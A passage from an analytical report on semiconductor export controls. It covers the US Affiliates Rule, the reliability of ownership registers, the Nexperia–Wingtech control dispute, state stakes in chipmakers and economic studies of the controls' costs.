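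One of the nine was Kunyu Lancheng, a Beijing technology company. On 20 October 2025 its registered owners were two private individuals. The next day it registered Suochen Digital as its 55 per cent owner, as Suochen's *Announcement on the Purchase of Kunyu Lancheng* (2025, in Chinese) shows. The company kept its name and legal representative, and its new business licence still classed it as "invested in or controlled by natural persons". An exporter who relied on that classification would have missed the listed owner.

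Kharon also points to two European companies under Hong Kong DEMX, Fasmoe in the UK and Innovatech in Hungary. Innovatech seems to do almost no business. Suochen reported that Innovatech lost 94 yuan, about $13, from May 2025 to the end of the year. An ownership search can find many companies that the rule covers without showing which of them buy anything.

### Sources of ownership information

| Source | What it usually shows | Who checks it |
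|---|---|---|
| Public company register | Legal owners and directors | The registrar, often only for completeness |
| Beneficial ownership register | People at the top of the chain | The registrar, and in some countries banks that report mismatches |
| Stock exchange filings | Subsidiaries, large shareholders and acquisitions | Auditors for the accounts, and market regulators |
| Customer's certificate | What the buyer states about its owners and its use of the goods | The exporter |
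| Export licence application | Listed owners, their stakes and how the exporter found them | BIS and other agencies |
| Commercial database | Links that a vendor has assembled from public records | The vendor |

Stock exchange filings are probably the best public source on who owns a company, because investors rely on them and a company that lies risks penalties at home. They helped trace Masijie's ownership only because a company further up the ownership chain was listed in Shanghai. A private group that bought Masijie would not have had to publish such a filing.

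Public registers can still reveal a lot about who owns a company. Sayari's *BIS50*, a brochure from another seller of ownership data, describes an Ecuadorian cable company called Latamfiberhome. Neither its name nor its English website points to a foreign owner, but anyone who thought to check Ecuador's company records could find in one step that 51 per cent belongs to FiberHome, a Chinese company that BIS listed in 2020.

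An exporter can easily ask a customer to certify who its owners are, and the customer knows this better than anyone else. But a customer that is hiding something has a reason to lie. TSMC relied on its customer for information about who would use a chip that later turned up in a Huawei product. If a certificate turns out to be false, it can still be evidence that the exporter acted in good faith.

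Databases save exporters from searching each country's records themselves, but they repeat the mistakes in those records. Sellers' claims about the scale of the problem should also be read with caution. In one brochure, Sayari estimates the number of unlisted companies covered by the Affiliates Rule at "tens of thousands" in one passage and at thousands in another.

### Beneficial ownership laws

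The United States has largely stopped requiring its own companies to report who owns them. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required an estimated 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report, and they can leave out American owners. The reports were never public, so the change deprives investigators of a source but doesn't affect what exporters can see. The loss matters for chips because the Affiliates Rule does not cover American companies. A listed party could set up a company in Delaware and use it to buy goods in the United States. The company would need a licence to ship them abroad, but FinCEN would have no record of who owned it.

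The European Union has moved from public registers to restricted ones. A 2018 directive required member states to open their beneficial ownership registers to everyone. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down this requirement as a disproportionate intrusion into owners' private lives, and the Netherlands and Luxembourg closed their registers within days. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a "legitimate interest", such as journalists investigating money laundering and companies checking whether a business partner is linked to it. Member states had until July 2026 to put this access rule into law. An exporter that only wants to know whether a Dutch customer has a listed Chinese shareholder may have to argue that its reason qualifies. From July 2027, a new regulation will make the definition of a beneficial owner more uniform across the EU.

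The UK's register is still free and open to the public. Since 2016, companies have had to name the people who hold more than 25 per cent of their shares or votes, or control them in other ways. Private companies also disclose their shareholders, so a search for Fasmoe should lead to its Hong Kong parent. For years Companies House, the UK registrar, published nearly everything it received without checking. It gained powers to question and reject filings in March 2024. In November 2025 it began to require proof of identity from new directors and owners, and gave existing ones a year to comply. This should remove invented people from the register, but a real person can still pose as the owner on someone else's behalf.

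China began to require beneficial ownership filings in November 2024 and gave existing companies a year to comply. Small companies with simple ownership are exempt. Chinese authorities can use the data and banks can consult it for customer checks, but the public has no access. State-controlled companies name their legal representative, usually a senior manager, as the beneficial owner, so even an exporter who could see the filing would learn little about which state body owns the company.

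| | Who has to file | Who counts as an owner | Who can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Foreign companies registered in a US state | Holders of 25%, or people with substantial control | Authorities, and banks with the company's consent |
| European Union | Companies formed in member states | Holders of 25% or more from July 2027, or controllers | Authorities, banks and people with a legitimate interest |
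| United Kingdom | Most companies | Holders of more than 25%, or controllers | Anyone |
| China | Most companies | Holders of 25%, or controllers | Authorities and banks |

Foreigners have also found it harder to use China's ordinary company records. In 2023 Chinese data providers, including Wind and Qichacha, limited what overseas users could see. The same year, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained its Chinese staff. Exporters can still read the stock exchange filings of groups like Suochen, but for private Chinese companies they increasingly depend on data vendors, whose access could shrink.

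### Disclosure in return for contracts and grants

Governments learn more about ownership from companies that want something from them. An American company that needs access to classified defence work must report any foreign owner with 5 per cent or more of its shares, along with other foreign ties such as debts and directors. A Pentagon agency reviews these reports and can require changes, such as keeping foreign shareholders out of certain decisions. Other bidders for federal contracts name their immediate owner and the company at the top of their group.

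The CHIPS Act, which subsidises American fabs, makes recipients look into who owns other companies. Recipients may not do joint research with a "foreign entity of concern" or sign licensing deals with one for sensitive technology. These entities include parties on the Entity List and companies at least 25 per cent owned by the governments of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Recipients must also notify the Commerce Department before they expand chip production in those countries.

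These thresholds are far lower than the 50 per cent in the Affiliates Rule. The government can ask more here because it deals with relatively few companies and can withhold the money until it is satisfied. Even so, some contractors hide who owns them, and in 2019 the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 32 such cases. In one, a foreign manufacturer posing as American supplied faulty parts that led to the grounding of at least 47 fighter aircraft. The office chose cases that had already come to light, so its review does not show how often contractors hide their ownership.

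### How accurate the registers are

*The Companies We Keep* (2018), a report by the anti-corruption group Global Witness, found more than 4,000 supposed owners under the age of two in the UK register, including one who had not yet been born. Many of these obvious errors were probably typing mistakes, but they show that nobody was checking the entries.

Missing information is a larger problem. *Catch Me If You Can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) examined a separate UK register, in which foreign companies that own UK property must disclose their beneficial owners. For 109,000 of the 152,000 properties they held, or about 71 per cent, essential information about the owners was missing or not public. Often this was legal because, for example, an owner could hold the property through a trust whose details the register kept private.

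The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, reported in 2022 that 52 per cent of the countries it assessed had the necessary laws on company ownership, but only 9 per cent were applying them effectively.

Studies like these detect gaps and impossible entries more easily than plausible lies. If the businessman's sister registers as the owner with a genuine passport, no search of the register will expose her. The results also come from work on property and money laundering, so they do not measure the reliability of the Chinese records that chip exporters need most.

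### Red Flag 29

The Affiliates Rule made exporters responsible for finding out who owns their customers. BIS called this an "affirmative duty" and imposed strict liability, so an exporter can break the rule without knowing that its customer has a listed owner. The exporter's knowledge affects only the size of the penalty. The law firm ArentFox Schiff called the obligations "eye-popping" in *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List*.

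BIS also added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, to its guidance for exporters. It applies when an exporter knows that a buyer has a listed owner but cannot find out how large that owner's stake is.

| What the exporter knows | What it has to do when the rule is in force |
|---|---|
| Listed parties own at least 50% | Get a licence, unless an exception applies |
| Listed parties own a significant stake below 50% | Investigate whether the goods could reach them |
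| A listed party owns an unknown share (Red Flag 29) | Determine the share, or get a licence unless an exception applies |
| No listed owner has come to light | May ship, but is liable if a listed owner turns out to hold 50% |

Red Flag 29 seems to give exporters a reason not to investigate ownership, since an exporter who finds a listed shareholder has to stop, while one who never looked can ship. Strict liability is meant to correct this, but it works only if BIS is likely to discover the violation, and BIS would have to find the hidden owner that the exporter missed.

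An exporter applying for a licence has to name the listed owners and explain how it tried to determine their stakes and why it failed. If officials establish that the stakes are below 50 per cent, they return the application and tell the exporter that it needs no licence because of those owners. Exporters can therefore use an application to ask the government about a company's ownership. Otherwise, the exporter is unlikely to get a licence. When it announced the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) stressed that exporters "can always apply", but acknowledged that it generally presumes denial.

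Exporters need to look beyond a company's majority owner. *Beware of Affiliates*, a guide to the rule by the law firm WilmerHale, advises them to identify every listed shareholder of a covered company, however small its stake, because the company is subject to the strictest terms that apply to any of them. For Masijie, that means checking Jingjia's terms as well as Suochen's.

BIS's figures give little idea of what all this costs. The 245 extra licence applications it expected each year would take 29.4 minutes each, and 35 requests for exclusion would take 15 hours each:

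245 × 29.4 minutes + 35 × 15 hours ≈ 120 + 525 = 645 hours

That is less than half a year's work for one person, and it covers only the paperwork. Most of the effort goes into checking customers who turn out not to need a licence. The task is hardest for a small distributor with thousands of customers and no database subscription.

Red Flag 29 is suspended with the rest of the Affiliates Rule. BIS has promised to consider the public comments on the rule in later rulemaking. In the meantime, exporters of AI chips still have to know where a buyer's ultimate parent is to use the exemption for American-owned buyers in Malaysia and four other countries. Morrison Foerster notes that they also have to report sales made under the exemption.

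### Should the buyer, the exporter or the state find the owners?

Buyers can identify their owners most easily, but BIS has little power over a Chinese company that lies. Requiring buyers to disclose their owners works best when they need something the government controls, such as a defence contract or approval to receive AI chips. Even a false answer can help investigators, because it gives them a statement to disprove.

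Exporters are easier to punish. They also see things a register doesn't show, such as an unusual order or a delivery address that belongs to another company. But they cannot force anyone to disclose a shareholder, and a hundred suppliers may each have to research the same customer. Under strict liability, many exporters will refuse customers whose ownership is unclear, including harmless ones.

The state could research ownership once and publish the results. It has intelligence that no exporter can match, and it learns more from licence applications, an example of the information effect that Farrell and Newman describe. In Suochen's case, an official could have taken most of the names from one table in a public document. But a published list would soon be out of date, as Suochen's nine later acquisitions show.

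It would make more sense to combine an official list with exporters' own checks. BIS could publish the names of the covered companies it already knows about, as the rule allows, and state that the list is incomplete. Exporters would then spend less time on easy cases like Suochen's and more on unclear ones. A supplier that had checked the official list, obtained a certificate and searched the public records could also face a lower penalty if it still missed an owner.

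Publishing more ownership data would also help. A public register of corporate shareholders would expose few private individuals, so it would largely avoid the privacy objection that persuaded the EU court. It would show the links between Masijie, Suochen Digital and Shanghai Suochen, which are all between companies. It would also reveal connections that a 50 per cent rule does not cover, such as the common owner of SwaySure and the toolmaker SiCarrier. It would not identify nominees, people who hold shares for someone else.

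Some companies that buy for listed firms have no ownership link to them. In September 2025 BIS listed two companies, GMC Semiconductor Technology and Jicun Semiconductor Technology, for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for two listed SMIC companies. BIS did not claim that SMIC owned either buyer. Shipping records and inspections are more likely to reveal such buyers than ownership registers are. Similarly, Kharon used procurement records to find that Masijie had bid for Chinese military contracts. Such information helps exporters even while the Affiliates Rule is suspended, because some goods need a licence if the buyer serves the Chinese military, regardless of who owns the buyer.

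## Changing who controls a company: Nexperia, investment screening and state shareholdings

The 50 per cent rule restricts what a company can buy based on who owns it. Governments can also change who controls a company by undoing a purchase, buying the company or taking a stake in it. In autumn 2025 the Dutch authorities used rarer powers against the Chinese owner of the chipmaker Nexperia. The owner lost control of Nexperia's head office but kept control of its factories in China.

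### A Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen

Nexperia makes transistors, diodes and other simple chips, most of which cost a few cents. It ships more than 110 billion a year, and they go into almost everything with a circuit board. The company grew out of the semiconductor division of Philips and is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that the Chinese electronics group Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion). Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

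Nexperia makes most of its wafers in its own factories in Germany and the UK. Its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into chips, package them and test them. The company needs both the European and the Asian sites to supply customers.

In late 2023 Nexperia's management asked the Dutch economics ministry to help it gain recognition as a Dutch company, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia*. Nexperia's Chinese ownership had already caused trouble with several Western governments. Dutch and other European managers drew up plans for an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock market listing. Zhang called the plans "unacceptable", according to DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

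BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, but the listing did not yet restrict Nexperia. By June 2025, Nexperia and the Dutch government knew that Washington was preparing the Affiliates Rule, which would cover Nexperia, according to Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026). US officials told Dutch officials at a meeting on 12 June that Zhang would almost certainly have to leave, according to the minutes.

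### The minister's order and the court's

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September 2025. The next day the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia. The 1952 law lets ministers give companies orders to keep essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had used it before, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*.

For up to a year, Nexperia needed the government's approval for decisions such as moving parts of the company or dismissing executives. Karremans could veto harmful decisions, but the order did not let him run the company or choose its managers. He gave parliament his reasons in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025), dated 19 November. He accused Zhang of moving money, technology and production equipment to another company Zhang controlled, and of planning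 to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites once the transfer had gone far enough.

On 1 October several Nexperia directors took their own complaint to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that deals with company disputes. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a casting vote and put all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator. It confirmed these measures on 7 October after an emergency hearing. The court, not the minister, took control away from Wingtech, although the Dutch state joined the case and supported the directors' requests.

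One of the directors' complaints was that Zhang had ordered Nexperia to buy $200 million worth of silicon wafers from another of his companies, about three times as much as it needed. The judges thought this "bordered on recklessness".

In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the judges found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care. They also saw signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues, broken agreements with the ministry and restricted the powers of European managers. The court will not decide whether this amounts to mismanagement until two investigators have reported.

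### How a cheap chip stopped car factories

On 4 October 2025 China began to require export licences for everything Nexperia's Chinese sites sent abroad. Companies did not know how to get a licence or how long it would take, so deliveries dried up. Some customers had to stop production, including Honda, which halted a car plant in Mexico.

Other companies make transistors and diodes much like Nexperia's. But parts for cars have to pass standard reliability tests. The supplier that builds a brake or engine controller then has to test the new part in its own circuit and get the carmaker's approval. This can take months, and a carmaker that had approved only Nexperia's version of a part had no alternative in the meantime. The parts are so cheap that it would have paid ten times the price, but paying more did little to shorten the tests.

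Nexperia's chips were therefore a chokepoint only until customers could approve replacements or find stock elsewhere. By March 2026 carmakers had found solutions, according to CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026). EUV machines are a more lasting chokepoint because fabs have no alternative to test.

The Dutch order could not counter China's measure. Karremans had designed the order so that production and exports could continue everywhere, but he had no authority over goods leaving Chinese ports.

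### Who controls the factory in Dongguan

The court's measures gave Nexperia's new management the legal right to direct its Chinese subsidiaries. But local managers at the largest site, in the southern Chinese city of Dongguan, stopped following instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen.

According to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), the Chinese managers took the subsidiaries' official seals, opened new bank accounts and told customers to pay into them. In China a company's seal authenticates its contracts and other documents, so whoever holds it can act in the company's name. The head office would have needed help from the Chinese authorities to get the seals back, but the authorities sided with Wingtech.

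Nexperia still controlled the European factories that supplied the wafers, so each side could stop the other's production. At the end of October, Nexperia announced that it had stopped sending wafers to its Chinese plant, saying the plant refused to pay for them.

On 30 October, Bloomberg Government's *Nexperia’s Chinese Owner Demands Reinstatement of Ousted CEO* (2025) reported that Wingtech insisted any deal to restart exports include Zhang's return. After Trump and Xi met that day, the Chinese government agreed to let companies apply for exemptions without waiting for Zhang's return, and some chips began to leave China again. On 19 November, Karremans suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill.

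He gave up little by doing so, because the court's measures kept Zhang out and Nexperia still has to tell the ministry if it moves equipment or know-how between its sites. Some reporters took the suspension to mean that Wingtech had regained control of Nexperia. *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025) carries a correction on this point.

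Each half of the company has since been replacing what the other supplied. The Chinese business now buys wafers from Chinese suppliers and claimed to have enough for all of 2026, according to Techzine's *Nexperia live blog*. That claim may have been optimistic, since Wingtech later blamed the missing European wafers for lower production and a loss in the first half of the year. The Chinese business also built its own IT system for orders and accounts after losing access to staff accounts in March, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026).

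Nexperia has been adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. In May 2026 it said it was supplying many products as usual and that the rest would return to normal during the year (Nexperia's *Company message* (2026)). As the split continues, each side becomes less able to hurt the other by withholding supplies and has less reason to reunite the company.

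### Lawsuits in two countries

Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its managers in Dongguan in May 2026 under China's law against carrying out foreign sanctions. It demanded 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and the return of its control over Nexperia. AsiaOne reported in *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026) that the court froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment business in August. The freeze included their stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia (2026) said the freeze did not affect its daily operations. That is plausible, because it had already lost control of its main Chinese businesses, but it can no longer sell the frozen stakes.

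On 2 November 2026 the Dongguan court barred the defendants from selling or diluting shares in Nexperia and from disposing of certain patents and other assets, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). The same day, a court in The Hague barred Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary from using a Chinese judgment in the EU to limit Nexperia's rights over its own technology.

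That week Nexperia announced a $2 billion claim in the Netherlands against Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese subsidiaries. The company says they have run the Chinese business outside its control since October 2025 and set up a competing supply chain (Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026)).

The Enterprise Chamber went further on 11 November, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), which reconstructs the ruling from statements by both sides. Wingtech must withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. In one, it demands all the shares in Nexperia's Dutch operating company free of charge if the Dutch investigation continues. Wingtech must also stop obstructing Nexperia's business and may not use the Dongguan order to block a sale of assets or the search for a long-term solution. Most violations carry a penalty of €5 million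 each or per day, up to €100 million per obligation and €300 million in total.

At €5 million a day, Wingtech's fines would reach the limit for one obligation in 20 days. The overall limit is about 7 per cent of what Wingtech paid for Nexperia, so it might decide that defying the court is worth the fine. Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)).

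| Claim | Who makes it | What courts had decided by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang put his other companies' interests ahead of Nexperia's | Nexperia's directors | The Enterprise Chamber found a badly handled conflict of interest, but has not ruled on mismanagement |
| Zhang planned to close or shrink the European sites | Dutch economics minister | Not among the findings the court announced in February |
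| Wingtech is using Chinese lawsuits to undermine the Dutch rulings | Nexperia | The Enterprise Chamber agreed and called this an "abuse of law", according to Nexperia |
| Wingtech and others owe Nexperia $2 billion | Nexperia | No decision |
| Nexperia and its managers owe Wingtech 8 billion yuan | Wingtech | The Dongguan court froze assets but has not held a trial |

The Dutch ruling also allows the court-appointed officials to look for investors. The officials say they will gauge interest in a majority or minority stake, but have not decided to reduce Wingtech's holding. Wingtech says the officials had already written to it with their preferred plan, called "Two Circles". Under this plan, Wingtech would keep the Chinese business and a minority stake in the rest, which outside investors would control.

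The officials have a strong reason to want such an investor, because the American Affiliates Rule is based on ownership and Wingtech still owns Nexperia, even though it cannot vote its shares. If the rule returns on 10 January 2027, Nexperia will probably need an exemption to keep buying American goods freely, unless Wingtech's stake falls below 50 per cent. But an investor would risk breaking the Dongguan court's order, which will worry any company with business in China.

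### Screening purchases: Newport Wafer Fab

Investment screening lets a government review the purchase of a company and block it, attach conditions or, in some countries, order the buyer to sell the company afterwards. The Dutch screening law took effect in 2023 and applies only to purchases made since September 2020. Wingtech had gained control of Nexperia before then, which helps explain why Karremans used an emergency law from 1952.

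The UK used investment screening to reverse a purchase by Nexperia. In July 2021 Nexperia raised its stake in Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales, from 14 to 100 per cent. Ministers at first let the purchase go ahead. A new law that came into force in January 2022 allowed the government to review deals completed since November 2020, and in November 2022 it ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of the factory. The government feared that Nexperia could gain access to expertise in compound semiconductors, which combine several elements and have military uses, because several companies near Newport work on them.

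Nexperia objected that it had rescued a struggling factory. It had also offered to stay out of compound semiconductors and to give the government a role in managing the site. But officials would have had to monitor those commitments for years, which a sale made unnecessary. The American company Vishay bought the fab for $177 million and took over in March 2024.

The British government gained the power to remove an owner and vet the next one, but it could not make anyone invest in Newport. Nexperia also kept anything it had learned there in almost three years. The order did not affect Nexperia's older factory near Manchester, so Wingtech continued to own a British fab. Screening does not always end in a ban. The Dutch government examined Nexperia's purchase of Nowi, a start-up in Delft, and cleared it.

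### Buying the company: JSR

Japan went further with the photoresist maker JSR. In June 2023 the Japan Investment Corporation, a state-backed fund, offered about 900 billion yen ($6.4 billion) for the whole company, roughly a third more than its market value. JSR had sought the deal itself. Its chief executive, Eric Johnson, argued that Japan had too many small suppliers of chip materials and that JSR could lead mergers more easily without impatient shareholders. JSR left the stock exchange in June 2024, and the fund plans to relist it after several years.

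As owner, the fund can choose JSR's directors, accept years of low profits and refuse to sell the company to foreign buyers. The purchase added little to Japan's power to withhold photoresists, because the government could already control their export. The fund also cannot force mergers on rivals such as Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, whose shareholders would have to agree.

Even this purchase of a Japanese company by a Japanese fund needed approval from the Chinese competition authority, because of the size of JSR's sales in China. Getting that approval delayed the offer by about three months.

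### Taking a minority stake: Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy almost 10 per cent of Intel, the only American company that both designs advanced processors and makes them in its own fabs. It paid $20.47 a share:

433.3 million shares × $20.47 ≈ $8.9 billion

The money came from grants that the Biden administration had already promised Intel, mostly under the CHIPS Act. Two weeks earlier, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past investments in China, but Tan kept his job.

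The agreement gives the government less power than an ordinary shareholder of that size might expect. The government gets no board seat and no special right to information, and it must vote with the board on most questions. Its clearest source of influence is an option to buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority control of its foundry business. Using the option would dilute the other shareholders, so they have a reason to oppose giving up control, but the option does not prohibit it.

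The government's shareholding also does not bring customers to Intel. The government can encourage Nvidia or Apple to order chips from Intel, but its shares in Intel give it no authority over those companies. Any influence it has over them comes from its other powers, such as tariffs and export licences.

| Action | What the state gained | What it did not gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch order to Nexperia | A veto over moving assets and know-how, for up to a year | Control of the Chinese factories or the right to choose managers |
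| UK order on Newport Wafer Fab | A new owner that it had vetted | A say in what the fab makes |
| Japanese purchase of JSR | The full rights of an owner | Power to merge JSR with unwilling rivals |
| US stake in Intel | A share in any gains and an obstacle to selling the foundry business | A board seat or a free vote |

### Objections from investors and from China

Intel's other shareholders had some reason to complain. The government paid about a sixth less than the market price on the day of the announcement, and it paid with grants that Intel had expected to receive without giving up shares. Intel warned investors that having the government as a shareholder could hurt its sales abroad, which had brought in 76 per cent of its revenue the year before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied that taxpayers should get something for their money. He did not address the conflict of interest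 that the stake creates for his department, which decides on export licences for Intel and its competitors.

Wingtech calls the treatment of its stake in Nexperia an expropriation driven by prejudice against Chinese investors. The Enterprise Chamber replies that the shares still belong to Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching, that the administrator holds them only temporarily, and that Yuching kept one share so it could attend shareholder meetings.

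That answer is correct in law, but most of the value of owning a whole company lies in controlling it, and Wingtech has been without that control for more than a year. Its shares lost over 70 per cent of their value in 2026, and its revenue in the first nine months fell by 93 per cent, partly because it sold its electronics assembly business to another Chinese company, Luxshare. If outside investors take control of the European business against Wingtech's will, it will be much harder to call the measures temporary.

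Wingtech also objected to the court making its first rulings "in a single day" and to the Dutch state's part in the case, according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*. The objection about speed became much weaker in February, when the court reached the same result after hearing both sides.

Another objection is that the Netherlands acted for Washington. In his letter of 14 October, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, 2025), Karremans told parliament that he had neither taken instructions from another country nor consulted one. The court said that his order played no role in its own decision. Still, American officials had asked for Zhang's removal in June, and Karremans's order came one day after the Affiliates Rule. In *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Government of the Netherlands also acknowledges that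 it was trying to get Nexperia exempted from that rule.

The American threat and the complaints about Zhang are compatible explanations. The court saw signs that he changed Nexperia's strategy because he expected sanctions, so the threat may have caused some of the behaviour that the Dutch authorities then acted against. The threat also gave his European colleagues a reason to want him removed that was unrelated to the wafer orders.

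China's commerce ministry blames the Dutch government for the chip shortage. Chinese experts quoted in *Dutch legal moves on Nexperia seen to hurt tech progress* (Li and Wang, 2026) warn that political interference can only disrupt a global industry. The immediate cause of the shortage was China's own licence requirement, since the Dutch order did not restrict exports. But a government that acts against a Chinese owner should expect China to respond. In the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the Volt party agreed that Karremans had needed to act but compared him to a driver who had accelerated without updating his navigation. It asked whether he had correctly judged beforehand how China would react.

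Wingtech said in August that it could also bring an arbitration claim under the investment treaty between China and the Netherlands (Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026)). Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech May Seek USD8 Billion in Damages Over Nexperia Control Dispute* put the possible claim at $8 billion, considerably more than Wingtech paid for Nexperia. Arbitrators would have to decide whether a shareholder that keeps its shares but loses its voting rights has been expropriated.

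## What the controls cost and how long they work

When BIS puts a Chinese company on the Entity List, the company's American suppliers lose a customer, and the company has a reason to find or create new suppliers. Economists have measured parts of both effects. How long the controls work depends mainly on the new suppliers, because a chokepoint lasts only until buyers can get the same thing elsewhere.

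### What American suppliers lost

The most detailed study of American suppliers comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, collected the Chinese names on the Entity List, the Military End-User List and the Unverified List, and used a database of business ties to find their American suppliers. For 156 publicly traded suppliers, they examined 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when BIS listed a Chinese customer.

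They first estimated how each supplier's shares normally moved with the stock market, then looked for a difference after the listing:

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market

In the 20 days after a listing, the average supplier's shares lost 2.5 per cent, or $857 million of market value. The total comes from multiplying this by the number of suppliers:

$857 million × 156 ≈ $134 billion

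Crosignani and colleagues put the total at $130 billion. This figure reflects the future profits investors expected the suppliers to lose, and it may also reflect investors' fear of further controls.

The study also used company accounts from three years before the listing to three years after. It compared affected suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customer.

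| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change relative to similar firms |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average level |
| Cash flow | Down by a fifth of its average level |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Investment in buildings and equipment | No significant change |

Confidential records from 38 large banks show that the banks also cut term loans to affected suppliers, charged them higher interest and lent for shorter periods, but left their credit lines unchanged.

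The suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. Three years later they had no more American customers than before, and European and allied Asian customers did not make up a larger share. The suppliers had also pulled back from Chinese companies that BIS had not listed, ending 50 to 75 per cent more of these relationships than similar firms did and starting 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones in China. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that an unlisted customer might pass goods on or be added to the list later.

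The database records whether two companies do business but not how much, so a larger order from an existing customer would not count as a replacement. The main comparison also leaves out 17 cases in which a later listing hurt the supplier's shares more than the first. Including them gives similar but less precise results. More importantly, the study covers all industries and its company accounts end in 2022, so it provides little evidence about the country-wide chip controls that began that October.

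### Sales that moved to Europe and Japan

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission's research centre, examines those country-wide controls. It uses monthly trade figures for 32 types of chips, machines and materials from January 2017 to August 2024 to compare controlled products going to China with products and destinations that the US rules did not affect.

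US chip exports to China fell by 21 per cent, as Washington intended. US exports of chipmaking equipment did not change significantly, but other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66 per cent on average, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union and 65 per cent for Japan.

Bonnet and colleagues conclude that Chinese buyers turned to suppliers outside the United States. That probably explains part of the rise in purchases of European and Japanese machines, but if American equipment exports hardly fell, the extra machines cannot all have replaced American ones. Chinese fabs were also expanding with state support and stocking up before the Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their own rules.

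*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, models the much more drastic step of American companies ending all chip sales to China. These companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, EU firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion, Japanese firms $12 billion and mainland Chinese firms $9 billion.

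Long uses these figures to argue for keeping controls to a minimum. The figures also support making allies adopt the same controls, because less than an eighth of the lost sales would go to Chinese companies. Joint controls would stop foreign competitors from taking those sales, though American firms would still lose them.

### What happened to listed Chinese companies

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares Chinese companies on US export-control lists with other Chinese companies, both public and private, from 2012 to 2024. The three economists work at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. They found that listing reduced revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent, but had no significant effect on solvency, a measure of whether a company can pay its debts.

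Albertson and colleagues may have overstated these losses because they could not see whether a listed company had moved business into new, related companies, as Zhipu and Biren may have done. Revenue moved to an unlisted subsidiary would look like lost revenue.

The New York Fed study also found that listed Chinese companies replaced their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Their existing suppliers in other countries earned more. A new supplier may not be as good as the old one, though. Huawei got slower chips when it replaced TSMC with SMIC.

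Studies disagree on whether the controls increase or reduce innovation at the firms they target. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 2007 US rule on goods with military uses by comparing products the rule covered with products it narrowly excluded. Affected Chinese firms imported much less of the controlled products, spent 49 per cent more on research and filed 41 per cent more patents. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, found that the Entity List reduced both the number and the quality of listed firms' patents, mainly because the firms worked less with American inventors.

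Both results could be right, because the 2007 rule restricted particular goods, while an Entity List entry can also deter research partners. Listing hurt firms less if they already had many patents, which suggests that controls do least harm to the companies best able to build substitutes. But patents are a weak measure of that ability, since a company can file hundreds without producing a machine that a fab would buy.

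### How far China has replaced each step

Announcing a machine, building a working prototype and running the machine every day in a fab are very different achievements. Tom's Hardware points out that after building its own EUV prototype, ASML needed almost two decades to make the technology reliable enough for chip production.

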